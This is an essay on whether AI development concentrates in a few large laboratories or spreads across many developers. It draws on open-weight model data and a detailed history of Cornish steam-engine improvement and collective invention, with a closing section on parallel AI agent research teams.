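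High fixed costs would not concentrate all of AI development if each job needed its own model. A company could then specialise in translation or medical images and ignore what the largest laboratories were spending. Before large language models became widespread, some people expected AI to develop roughly this way.

### Did AI have to concentrate?

The engineer Eric Drexler set out the best-known version of this expectation in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposed that advanced AI would take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task, such as translating a language or testing a piece of software. Doing a task and learning to do it well would be separate services, so AI as a whole could improve without any single system improving itself. Drexler was mainly concerned with safety, and argued that a narrow service would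 have little reason or ability to take over the world. But because different firms could supply different services, his proposal also implies an industry with many developers.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Robin Hanson compared Drexler's report with an older debate about capitalism. Marx and Engels predicted that each industry would end up with one dominant monopolist and that these would merge into a few giant firms. This did not happen, and Hanson thinks economists understand why. A firm makes something itself when the work has to fit closely with its other decisions, or when it is hard to write a contract with an outside supplier. Otherwise it does better to buy, so most firms stay much smaller than the economy. Hanson suspected that people worried about AI were repeating the Marxists' mistake by assuming that one big system would be more efficient than many small ones.

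The critics Hanson quotes had a technical reason for their assumption. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that deep learning had shown that a system trained end to end, from raw input to final output, usually beats one people assemble from separate parts, as had happened in computer vision and language processing. Another critic pointed out that many complex tasks do not split neatly into pieces, and that merging many services is more efficient if they need similar abilities. Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems of the day had a lot of internal structure and that much larger systems would need more.

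The later success of foundation models is the main objection to the picture of many separate developers. A company trains a foundation model once, at great expense, on very broad data, and people can then adapt it cheaply to many tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and training a separate model for each costs $1 billion. A hundred different firms could each enter the market with $1 billion. Now suppose a general model costs $50 billion, and adapting it to a task costs $100 million. Covering all 100 tasks this way costs $60 billion instead of $100 billion, and the general model is cheaper for anyone covering at least 56 tasks. But only a firm that can raise $50 billion can build it. The hundred smaller firms may all survive, since each now needs only $100 million, but they all depend on the company that owns the general model.

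On this argument, concentration at the bottom and dispersal at the top have the same cause. Specialised models would also not disappear, because a general model is costly to run and a firm that only needs translation can save money by using a smaller one adapted to that job.

Events since 2019 support the foundation-model argument about training and Hanson's argument about much of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic buy their computing power from other companies, and thousands of firms build products on models they did not train. These are ordinary decisions to buy instead of make. But training a frontier model requires researchers to choose the data, experiments and hardware together, and under Hanson's own theory such closely coordinated work belongs in a single firm. He was mostly writing about whether firms would come to dominate whole economies, and five or ten companies can dominate frontier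 AI without coming close to dominating an economy.

The heavy use of Chinese models casts doubt on a stronger version of the foundation-model argument, which holds that a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute will have practically no customers. At one point in mid-July 2026, the top five models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models from many companies, were all Chinese, Fortune reports. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, put daily use of Chinese models in March at about 140 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for research on emerging economies. This evidence is limited because nobody outside these companies knows exactly how far behind they are in compute, and because their low prices mean that heavy use brings in little money.

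### Developers outside the largest laboratories

Most developers of open-weight models are established companies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 open language models. Chinese developers include Alibaba (which makes Qwen), DeepSeek, ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. Europe has Mistral, in France, and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. American developers include Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Google, Meta and OpenAI also release open models, and they are among the largest users of compute. Amazon and Microsoft have internal laboratories that work on large models, though Epoch AI judges these laboratories much less advanced than those of Google and Meta.

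Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked up to March 2026, American models for 723 million and European ones for 163 million. Two years earlier, Mistral's first models had been the most popular. Europe's share of new derivatives, which are models adapted from existing ones, fell from 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent in February 2026.

The people who make these derivatives are the closest modern counterpart to Britain's tweakers. Some fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal documents or drawings in a particular style. Others quantize it, storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on a cheaper computer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found that groups doing this work had become a new layer between the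 companies that train models and the people who use them.

This part of AI has become less concentrated by Longpre and colleagues' measures. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022. The image generator Stable Diffusion then attracted large communities of amateurs and small groups, and developers outside the top twenty eventually increased their share of downloads from 20 percent to more than 50 percent. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest uploader, a community that repackages other developers' models, had 16.4 percent of downloads, and DeepSeek was second with 9.6 percent. The ten largest shares imply an effective number of 18 to 22 developers, several times the number for frontier compute.

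But many of those uploaders started from the same few models. Lambert and Brand found that 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 used Qwen as their base and 11 percent used Meta's Llama, which is about as concentrated as having two equal-sized sources. Their data are more recent and cover only language models, which explains some of the difference from Longpre and colleagues' findings. The pattern also appears among scientists. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Qwen made up 49.9 percent of the open-weight choices in research papers that used a single family of models.

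This affects how independent modern tweakers are. A thousand people who adapt Qwen can each try a different idea, but a flaw in the original model may turn up in all of their versions. They also know less about the models they adapt than they used to. In 2022, 79.3 percent of downloads on Hugging Face were of models whose developers disclosed their training data, compared with 39 percent in 2025. A mechanic who took apart a loom could see every part of it, but someone can change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it without knowing what data it was trained on.

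Download counts are also imperfect evidence because automated software downloads small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers counts as one download. OpenRouter's records of actual use give a different ranking. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models handled 31 percent of the text that passed through the leading open models, and Xiaomi's handled 27 percent. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter less reliable because it has a limited set of users and leans towards models that are hard to get elsewhere. Both sources show that Chinese companies supply most of the open models people currently build on.

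Publishing the weights also spreads out the revenue, since anyone with enough chips can sell access to the model. Zhang reports that Zhipu released a model called GLM 5.3 Flash on August 26, 2026, and twelve competitors were offering it on OpenRouter within a day. By mid-September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88 percent to 22 percent in twenty days. DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. Open-weight developers therefore get much less revenue from their models to spend on compute for better ones, which makes it harder for them to join the leading group on their customers' money alone. Some, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, can also pay for AI out of their existing businesses.

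Application builders often turn existing models into products instead of training large models from scratch. The news outlet The Information found that Anthropic and OpenAI took 89 percent of the revenue of 34 AI start-ups, which together earned close to $80 billion a year. The other 32 averaged about $275 million each, and Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition had each passed $500 million. Hwang, who reports the same figures, notes that they leave out Google, Microsoft and other listed companies, and so overstate the two leaders' share of the market.

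It also leaves out most of the people who apply AI. A hospital that writes its own program to summarise patient notes, and doesn't sell it, has no AI revenue, and neither does an engineer who uses a model to redesign a pump. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such users there are. Like the mechanics who kept Cartwright's looms running, they are probably the largest group and the one that leaves the fewest records.

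## Did steam engines improve faster under one firm or under many engineers?

Boulton & Watt controlled the design of the most efficient steam engines in Cornwall, a mining county in south-west England, until its patent expired in 1800. Many independent engineers then took over. The engines still pumped water out of the mines and coal stayed expensive, so Cornwall offers an unusually direct comparison between one firm and many engineers.

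Coal reached the Cornish copper and tin mines by sea from Wales, so mine owners cared most about an engine's duty. Duty was the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot by burning a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. An engine with a duty of 10 million, for example, could raise 100,000 pounds of water 100 feet on one bushel.

Newcomen's engine wasted coal because it heated and cooled its cylinder at every stroke. John Smeaton tested a model engine by changing one part at a time. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) reports that the full-sized engine he built in 1772 had a duty (pounds of water raised one foot per bushel of coal) of 9.45 million, almost double earlier results. James Watt added a separate condenser, a second vessel where the steam could cool while the cylinder stayed hot. His engines reached 18 million at first and 26 million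 once the design matured. The engineer William Pole wrote in 1844 that the average duty of Cornish engines had risen since 1821 from 28 million to above 50 million, and that of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. A job that took 100 bushels of coal in Smeaton's engine took about 35 in the best Watt engine and fewer than ten in the best engine of the 1840s.

Most Watt engines did much worse than Watt's 26 million, so comparing that figure with a later average would be misleading. Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) gives an average of 19.6 million for seventeen of them in 1793. In a 1798 survey, the average was only 15.8 million, excluding two engines with doubtful figures, although the best engine reached 27 million. The table therefore separates the leading engines from the averages.

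| Engines | Period | Duty (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading engines | 1772–1778 | 9.45 to 18 | 11% |
| Leading engines | 1778–1788 | 18 to 26 | 3.7% |
| Leading engines | 1788–1798 | 26 to 27 | 0.4% |
| Leading engines | 1798–1813 | 27 to 26.4 | about zero |
| Leading engines | 1821–1844 | 47 to 100 | 3.3% |
| Average in Cornwall | 1793–1812 | 19.6 to 19.3 | about zero |
| Average in Cornwall | 1812–1821 | 19.3 to 28.2 | 4.3% |
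| Average in Cornwall | 1821–1844 | 28 to 50 | 2.6% |

Which arrangement looks faster depends on the dates. The duty of the leading engines rose by 4.1 percent a year from 1772 to 1798 and by 2.9 percent a year from 1798 to 1844, so the single firm looks faster over the full periods. But nearly all of the firm's gains came before 1788, and the later period begins with more than a decade of no progress. Counting only from 1813, the rate under many engineers is 4.4 percent a year.

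### How Boulton & Watt controlled the engine

Watt patented the separate condenser in 1769, and Parliament later extended the patent to 1800. Between 1777 and 1801 Boulton & Watt put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall. The firm supplied drawings, supervision and some of the most important parts at cost. It profited from an annual royalty of one third of what a mine saved on coal by not using a Newcomen engine.

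To calculate the saving, the two sides assumed that a Newcomen engine had a duty of about 7.04 million, which ignored Smeaton's improvements. Suppose such an engine would have burned 3,000 bushels in a month and the mine's Watt engine burned 1,000. The mine would have owed Boulton & Watt the price of 667 bushels, a third of the difference. Smeaton's engine would have needed only about 2,235 bushels for the same work, and using it as the standard would have reduced the royalty to the price of 412 bushels. The mine owners later complained about the standard used. Pole reports that the firm received nearly £180,000 from Cornwall for coal savings alone.

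The royalty also gave Boulton & Watt a reason to look after engines it did not own, since wasted coal reduced its income. Watt insisted that the boilers be fired carefully, and the partners checked the quality of parts made elsewhere.

The firm was much less helpful to engineers with rival designs. During a lawsuit in the 1790s, Watt announced in the Bristol newspapers that his patent covered six features, including a cylinder with a closed top, a piston pushed by steam, and a piston kept tight with oil or grease. Nuvolari explains in *Collective Inventions* that it was practically impossible to move beyond Newcomen's design without using at least one of them.

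In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower, a Cornish engineer, patented the compound engine, which uses the same steam twice, in one cylinder and then in a second. He found that it worked much better with a separate condenser, which Watt's patent covered. He asked Parliament to extend his own patent so that it would outlast Watt's, but Boulton & Watt opposed the request and Parliament refused it. The firm then sued Edward Bull, who was building simplified Watt engines for Cornish mines, and two engine makers in London. After winning in 1799, it also made the mines that used Hornblower's engines pay royalties.

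### The stall from 1800 to 1811

When the patent expired, Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton & Watt, and the firm called its local engineer, William Murdoch, back to Birmingham. Anyone could now build an engine with a separate condenser. But the mine owners were content to have escaped the royalties and neglected their engines. Nuvolari calls this a period of "slackness", and Pole's treatise has a section on the "great deterioration of the engines" that followed the firm's departure. In 1812 the average duty was slightly lower than in 1793.

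Cornish engineers kept inventing, taking out six steam-engine patents between 1802 and 1810. In 1806 Richard Trevithick proposed using high-pressure steam in pumping engines of Watt's type. The steam would enter the cylinder for only part of the stroke, then the valve would close and the expanding steam would push the piston the rest of the way. This gets more work out of each bushel of coal. Watt had tried expansion, but it gained little with low-pressure steam. Smaller high-pressure engines were already at work in Cornwall, according to a biography of Trevithick on Grace's Guide, a website on British industrial history, but mine owners feared that the steam would break the rods and valves of a large pumping engine.

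Cornwall lacked a way to find out which engines worked best. Boulton & Watt had compared each engine with the Newcomen standard to calculate its royalties. When the royalties ended, the mines lost both this regular measurement and the one party with a financial interest in every engine's performance. A mine owner with a wasteful engine might not have known it. The stall is good evidence that ending a monopoly and letting many engineers work freely does not by itself make a technology improve.

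### Did Watt's patent hold steam back?

The economists Boldrin and Levine, in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008), blame James Watt's patent for blocking high-pressure steam, and have suggested that it delayed the Industrial Revolution by a decade or two. According to *James Watt* (Cambridge University Press, 2009), they write that Britain added 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and 4,000 a year over the following thirty years. They also write that fuel efficiency "changed little" during the patent and rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

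The Cornish figures only partly support this. The duty of the leading engines nearly tripled between 1772 and 1798, although it changed little in the last ten of those years. From the early 1810s to 1835, average duty rose about 2.5-fold and the best engine's duty about 3.5-fold. The rise is close to fivefold only if one compares an average engine at the start with the best engine at the end. Boldrin and Levine also call Hornblower's engine "superior", but Nuvolari judges that its final version performed about as well as a Watt engine in good condition.

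In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, one of several replies they have written, George Selgin and John Turner (2011) accept that high-pressure steam developed only after 1800, but attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. They think Watt's patent may even have helped, by giving Trevithick a reason to return to an apparently obsolete kind of engine that it did not cover. They also argue that a general idea could not legally be patented, so the patent protected only the condenser itself (Organizations and Markets, *Intellectual Steam*, 2010). That may be right in law, but Watt publicly claimed far more and then won in court, so other engineers had good reason to be cautious.

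New archival material complicates the picture of Boulton & Watt as aggressive monopolists. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, uses it to argue that the partners were reluctant to sue and "ultimately willing to license". Nuvolari describes them as refusing to license improvements. Both accounts could be true if the partners refused for years before giving way.

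The stall after 1800 favours Selgin and Turner. If the patent had been the main obstacle to high-pressure pumping engines, the mines should have adopted them soon after it expired, but they waited twelve years. Boldrin and Levine could answer that engineers needed those years for experiments that the patent had prevented. That might explain why the new engines came late, but not why the old ones got worse. The patent probably obstructed some rival designs, including Hornblower's. It is much less likely to have delayed the whole Industrial Revolution by decades, because animals, wind and water still supplied most power in the early nineteenth century, as Nuvolari notes in *Data for engineering design*.

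### Lean's Engine Reporter

In 1811 a group of mine managers, known in Cornwall as captains, began publishing monthly results for their pumping engines. Joel Lean, a respected captain, compiled the reports, and after his death his family continued *Lean's Engine Reporter* until 1904. For each engine it listed the coal burned, the number and length of the strokes, the load, the cylinder size and the duty. The captains wanted to spread the best methods quickly and to make the engineers compete.

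Mines could have gained a great deal just by copying the best engines. In the 1798 survey, duties ranged from 6.1 million to 27.5 million, so the worst engine burned more than four times as much coal as the best for the same work. If all the engines with reliable figures had matched the best one, the average duty would have risen by 74 percent without any new inventions. That overstates what was possible, because small engines were naturally less efficient. Still, one old Boulton & Watt engine, at the Stray Park mine, doubled its duty from 16 million to 32 million within about three years of its first report.

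The reports also helped engineers design new engines when theory was little help. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could have a duty above 44 million, but the average Cornish engine in the reports reached 48.7 million that year. By comparing results, the Leans found that duty increased with the width of the cylinder up to about 80 inches and then fell. In 1859 the engineer James Sims recommended 85 inches, and advised mines that needed more power to install two engines instead of a larger one. The tables left out some important details, such as the boiler pressure and the moment when the valve closed, but engineers learned these from letters, conversations and visits to one another's engines.

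Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine at the Wheal Prosper mine in 1812 and did not patent it. Other engineers were free to copy it, and its layout became the standard for the "Cornish" engine. Trevithick took out five patents for steam engines, so he was not opposed to patenting. From 1816 to 1827 he was in South America, where he could not control what others did with the design.

Arthur Woolf, another Cornish engineer, tried Boulton & Watt's approach. In 1812 he returned from London with a patented high-pressure compound engine and asked for a share of the fuel savings. One of these engines reached a duty of 56 million in May 1816, then a record, but most mine owners waited for the patent to expire in 1818 before installing the design. In 1824 the mine owner John Taylor had Woolf build one compound engine and one single-cylinder engine to compare them. Nuvolari and Verbong (2001)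 report in *The Development of Steam Power Technology* that the single-cylinder engine reached 42 million and the compound engine 40 million. Since the compound engine was also more expensive, Woolf went back to building single-cylinder engines.

Woolf left a valuable new valve unpatented in 1823, and other Cornish engineers also left inventions unpatented. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4 percent before 1813 to 0.9 percent between 1813 and 1852, while its engineers were making the most efficient pumping engines in the country. Patent counts therefore greatly understate Cornish invention, just as they miss the many tweakers who never took out a patent.

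### Why rivals shared their results

Robert Allen calls this arrangement collective invention: rival firms openly share technical results and build on them. His original example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. When a firm built a blast furnace that was taller or hotter than usual, it told its competitors how the furnace was built and how well it performed. If the change had reduced costs, the next firm to build a furnace went a little further. Furnaces grew from 50 to 80 feet, and the temperature of the air blown into them rose from 600 to 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit, which saved a great deal of fuel. Cleveland's output rose from 275,000 tons of iron in 1854 to two million in 1873. No firm had to pay for a separate research programme, because firms experimented on furnaces they were building anyway.

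Cornish mine owners had a particular reason to share improvements, because many held stakes in several mines. Investors usually divided a mine into 64 shares. Suppose an investor holds eight shares in each of ten mines, and an improvement would save each mine £1,000 a year. The investor gains £125 a year if only one mine adopts it and £1,250 if all ten do, so secrecy would cost the investor money. The engineers worked for the mines on separate contracts, so a high published duty advertised their skill.

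These conditions were not common. People suggested similar reports for the textile districts several times, without success. In 1855 the Manchester Steam Users' Association adopted a weaker form of the idea, identifying firms by number unless they agreed to be named. Only a small proportion of steam users joined. Textile firms competed for customers, as do AI developers, which keep many of their methods secret.

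Mokyr considers collective invention marginal. In a passage Nuvolari quotes, he calls the practice "vulnerable and ephemeral" and counts only three well-documented successes: the Cornish engine, the Cleveland furnaces, and English clock- and instrument-making. Nuvolari responds with further candidates, including steamboats on American rivers, silk-making in Lyon, Dutch windmills and Viennese bentwood furniture. These cases show that Cornwall was not an isolated example, but they don't establish how much of the period's invention happened this way. The importance of the steam and iron industries is a better argument for taking the practice seriously than the number of cases.

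### How much of the improvement came from sharing?

Trevithick's engine appeared within about a year of the first reports, so it is hard to separate the effect of sharing from that of high-pressure steam. Lancashire provides a partial check. Its engineers were also free of Watt's patent after 1800 and could have used high-pressure steam, but they had no equivalent of Lean's reports, and low-pressure engines remained the usual choice until at least the late 1840s. One Lancashire engineer, Robert Armstrong, dismissed the Cornish figures as "gross exaggerations". But coal was cheaper in Lancashire, so mill owners had less reason to save it. Sharing may have mattered, but the price of coal could explain much of the difference.

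Growth in mining also helped. Duty rose fastest while copper mining was expanding and mines were ordering new engines, which gave engineers more chances to try new designs. Deeper mines also needed larger engines, which tended to have a higher duty whatever their design. Progress slowed after about 1846, and average duty slowly declined once mining went into recession after the 1850s, even though the Leans were still publishing results. Publishing results was therefore not enough to keep engines improving when investment dwindled and the easier gains had been made.

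Some of the rise could also have come from how people measured duty. Once engineers' reputations depended on published duty, they had a reason to exaggerate. Engineers held a trial to check the reports as early as 1815, but disputes continued. In 1847 William West moved his engines' reports to a rival publication, complaining that the *Reporter* understated their duty. Cheating could have inflated some records, but it is unlikely to explain a doubling of the average, because the mine owners paid for the coal and would have noticed if the savings weren't real.

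Even with these other causes, comparing the years before and after 1811 suggests that openness mattered more than just having many engineers. Cornwall had capable engineers and expensive coal throughout, and no blocking patent after 1800, but the average engine improved only after the mines began comparing results. Having many engineers then became more useful, because each could try a variation and the others could see whether it worked. Taylor wrote in 1830 that the mine owners were "not the partisans of any individual engineer". Some engineers kept building compound engines after the single-cylinder design had become dominant, which reduced the risk that everyone would settle on an inferior design.

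The case is less informative about major breakthroughs. Trevithick's pumping engine was essentially a Watt engine running on high-pressure steam, so the engineers who shared their results were improving an invention that a patent-holding firm had already developed. We can't tell from the Cornish figures whether those engineers would have invented the separate condenser themselves, or how long it would have taken.

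## Do many independent inventors or a few large laboratories make faster progress?

Whether many independent inventors or a few large laboratories make faster progress depends on how much a field gains from extra attempts, how often people repeat one another's work, what a worthwhile attempt costs, and how much inventors tell each other. Cornish engineers could try new ideas cheaply because the mines needed engines anyway, and from 1811 they could all see which ideas worked. Many fields lack one or both of these advantages. In frontier AI, the cost of attempts clearly favours the large laboratories, but the other factors favour them less. The economy also needs people who can apply what the laboratories invent.

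### The best of many attempts

If many people work on the same problem and everyone then adopts the best solution, extra searchers can only help, but how much they help depends on how widely their attempts vary. In a simple case, the value of an attempt follows an exponential distribution, in which most attempts have modest value and higher values quickly become rarer. The expected value of the best of *n* attempts is then the average value multiplied by (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*). The second attempt therefore raises the expected best by 1/2 of the average value, and the 750th raises it by 1/750 of the average value.

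If 750 workshops and five laboratories each make one attempt, the best workshop result is worth 7.2 times the average attempt, and the best laboratory result is worth 2.3 times the average. With 150 times as many attempts, the workshops' best result is only about three times as valuable.

Great successes may be more common than under the exponential distribution. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, doubling a high threshold makes an attempt a quarter as likely to exceed it. About one attempt in 400 is then worth more than ten times the average, compared with one in 22,000 under the exponential. The table gives the expected best result as a multiple of the average attempt.

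| Attempts | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 750 | 7.2 | 24.3 |

Under the Pareto distribution, the 750 workshops do about 12 times better than the five laboratories. Nobody knows which distribution is closer to the truth. A few British patents attracted most of the attention before 1841, which suggests that major inventions have a heavy tail like the Pareto. Small improvements to a familiar machine probably vary less.

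These figures assume that a laboratory's attempt is no better than a workshop's, which is unfair to a laboratory with 150 times as much money as a workshop. The five laboratories would match the 750 workshops if the laboratories' attempts were on average about three times as valuable in the exponential case, or 12 times in the Pareto case.

A laboratory can also make many attempts. Gilliam, in *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*, describes how Thomas Edison and his assistant Charles Batchelor made light-bulb filaments from hickory, ginger root, coconut fibre and almost any other fibrous material they could get. Edison rejected more than 6,000 specimens. Most of his employees worked on research he had chosen, so hiring more of them gave him more attempts but few new opinions about what to try. Gilliam thinks the laboratory would probably have stopped functioning without him. General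 Electric's later research laboratory usually ran many unrelated projects at once.

When inventors work on different things, their progress is the sum of their improvements, not the best single result. One workshop's better loom and another's better pump are both useful. If 750 workshops and five laboratories each make one improvement of similar value, all to different processes, the workshops achieve 150 times as much as the laboratories. Much of the work of Britain's tweakers added up in this way, and such gains are the best argument for having many inventors.

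Improvements to AI training can also add up, provided one developer knows about all of them, but their effects may overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined several well-known improvements to language models and cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the improvements' separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

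### When inventors repeat one another

A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many cars, and the second car is as useful as the first. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of the same discovery, by contrast, is worth almost nothing. Economists usually allow for this by assuming that research output grows as effort raised to a power below one. With 150 times as many researchers, output is 33 times as high if the power is 0.7, but only 7.4 times as high if it is 0.4.

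Estimates of this power are mostly guesses. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, an Alignment Forum post, one reader suggests that 1,000 AI research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. A reply describes 0.4 as a strong penalty, since having 50 times as many workers would help only as much as making the original workers about five times faster. A single power is also unlikely to hold at every scale. At 0.4, a thousand researchers would achieve no more than one researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe, but the same figure might be reasonable for a project that grows from 100 people to 1,000.

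Central direction can prevent some of this duplication. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally promising ideas and 750 researchers. If each researcher picks an idea at random, without knowing what the others have picked, they will try about 528 different ideas. One organisation that gave everybody a different idea would cover 750. If the researchers were instead split among five laboratories, each coordinating its own 150 people perfectly but keeping its plans secret, they would cover about 556. That is hardly more than with random picking, because the laboratories can't avoid repeating each other's ideas.

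Real researchers tend to pursue the ideas that look best, so they probably repeat one another more than this example implies. Some repetition is useful, though, because a good idea can fail the first time if somebody carries it out badly.

Even researchers who never duplicate one another's work may have to wait for one another's results. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many engineers there are, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. Better tools can let more people work usefully at once. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, engineers could test many changes at the same time.

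Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of tools for experiments. British workshops were unlikely to run short of tools because they could experiment separately on thousands of machines. A laboratory that puts a million AI agents on one training system might run short of them quickly.

### Ten thousand agents in one laboratory

A frontier developer with enough chips can have more searchers than an industrial district. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how best to organise many AI agents. They gave the agents 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, including writing faster programs for graphics chips, putting a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, and exploiting flaws in a browser. A program scored every attempt, and only the best counted. The agents all used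 Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model.

When agents worked independently, increasing their number from 50 to 100 added little. Fifty agents achieved between 81 and 100 percent of the gain from 100, depending on the task. The researchers then divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten and let each team's members share notes on a forum. The best team beat the best independent agent on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 percent higher on average. On the proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, while the best independent agent scored 19.0.

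Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and the ten small teams beat it by 8 to 30 percent. On two of these tasks, the independent agents also beat the large team.

Wang and colleagues explain the results with a formula similar to the calculation for the workshops. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best of *N* attempts is roughly the average score plus the standard deviation times the square root of 2 ln *N*. Working in a team raises the average. On a task of classifying the points in a network, one agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten averaged 79.0. Ten teams also have ten chances of an unusually good result, while a single team of 100 has only one. The formula correctly predicted whether small teams would beat independent agents on nine of the 12 tasks. It was less accurate when scores were far from normally distributed.

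The experiment also compared many cheap searchers with a few expensive ones at equal cost. Teams using the small model scored higher than five runs of GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model from OpenAI, on four of eight tasks, so the two approaches did about equally well.

If companies behaved like these agents, ten medium-sized laboratories would make faster progress than a hundred individuals or one giant laboratory. But the scoring program identified the best idea immediately, without any effort by the agents. Researchers may need months to learn which of two ideas is better, and a company can't be sure that its rivals will share what they learn.

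Agents also repeat one another's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes and results while working on libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Two submitted the same change about two minutes apart because neither could see what the other was about to try. One of them later posted a note claiming its next topic, but the two still overlapped again. In *TIDE* (2026), agents that could not see one another's work found only a couple of distinct problems in each case. Telling the later agents to look for less obvious problems did not solve this, and in one setting it made the results worse.

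It is unclear how much a manager would help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) found that agents with shared experience and specialised roles wrote programs with 1.9 to 27.5 percent less delay than those of agents exploring independently. They also did better than agents that shared experience without specialised roles. But Wang and colleagues found that their teams did better without an agent in charge of assigning work. A manager presumably has to choose assignments well, and the managers in that experiment used the same small model as the other agents.

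Agents that have worked on a problem for a long time may also get stuck. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel raised the average best score by 21 percent on one programming problem, but that score rose by only 1.2 percent during the second half of the budget. Letting the agents communicate did not prevent such plateaus. On another problem, a team whose agents periodically forgot their earlier work finished 15 percent ahead of agents that kept it. In industrial Britain, inventors such as Joseph Bramah moved between trades, so industries naturally gained people who did not know what had already been tried.

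The deeper problem is that agents running the same model approach problems in the same ways. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the earlier example of a field with 1,000 ideas, if a model's training leads it to consider only 100 of them, ten thousand copies can try at most 100 ideas, less than a fifth of what 750 researchers picking at random would cover. Five laboratories whose models each considered 100 ideas but had unrelated blind spots could together cover about 410.

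However, models from different companies may not differ much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 language models open-ended questions and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of the measured similarity arises because answers to the same question naturally resemble one another. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, but changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. They don't claim to have settled whether the problem is real. The questions in dispute include a request for a metaphor about time, and models that write similar metaphors might still propose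 different experiments.

Trammell expects that laboratories could eventually train AI teams to use a wider range of approaches than human teams do. AI agents can also share code and experimental records without years of education, and they won't leave to start a competitor. He notes that in some growth models this is a great advantage, because a company can invest in research without losing it to former employees. But it would also remove one of the main ways knowledge spread in industrial Britain, where skilled mechanics took their methods with them when they changed employers.

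### Projects too large for a workshop

Having many searchers doesn't help if none of them can afford a useful experiment. Suppose five laboratories have $1.5 billion each and 750 workshops have $10 million each, so each group has $7.5 billion. If a useful experiment costs $1 billion, the laboratories can run five, while the workshops can't run any unless they pool their money. If it costs $5 million, each group can run 1,500, and the workshops also bring 750 independent opinions about what to try.

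Edison's lighting business shows why some projects can't be left entirely to independent inventors. A better bulb was little use without a generator, underground cables, wiring in houses and a power station. Gilliam writes that Edison had to solve more than a hundred technical problems to light part of Manhattan. Independent inventors could have worked on each part, but somebody had to make the parts fit together and pay for the whole system before it earned anything.

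AI research has a further economy of scale, because some improvements help developers with more compute more. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design that language models adopted after 2017, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly easy target and about 1/29 to reach a harder one. The researchers estimate that it needed about 1/77 at the largest scales of 2017. Someone testing both designs on a small computer would have seen only a fraction of the transformer's eventual advantage.

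Most of the algorithmic changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every scale, but together these gave less than a tenfold gain. The researchers attribute most of the total improvement up to 2023 to changes whose benefits grew with scale. They extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the exact amounts are uncertain. But if the estimates are broadly right, algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones.

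Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reach a compatible conclusion from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the leading models' performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute used to train the top model rose about 5,000-fold, while progress shared by the whole field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Very few organisations could pay for a 5,000-fold increase. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as a "compute divide" that shuts less wealthy institutions out of frontier research.

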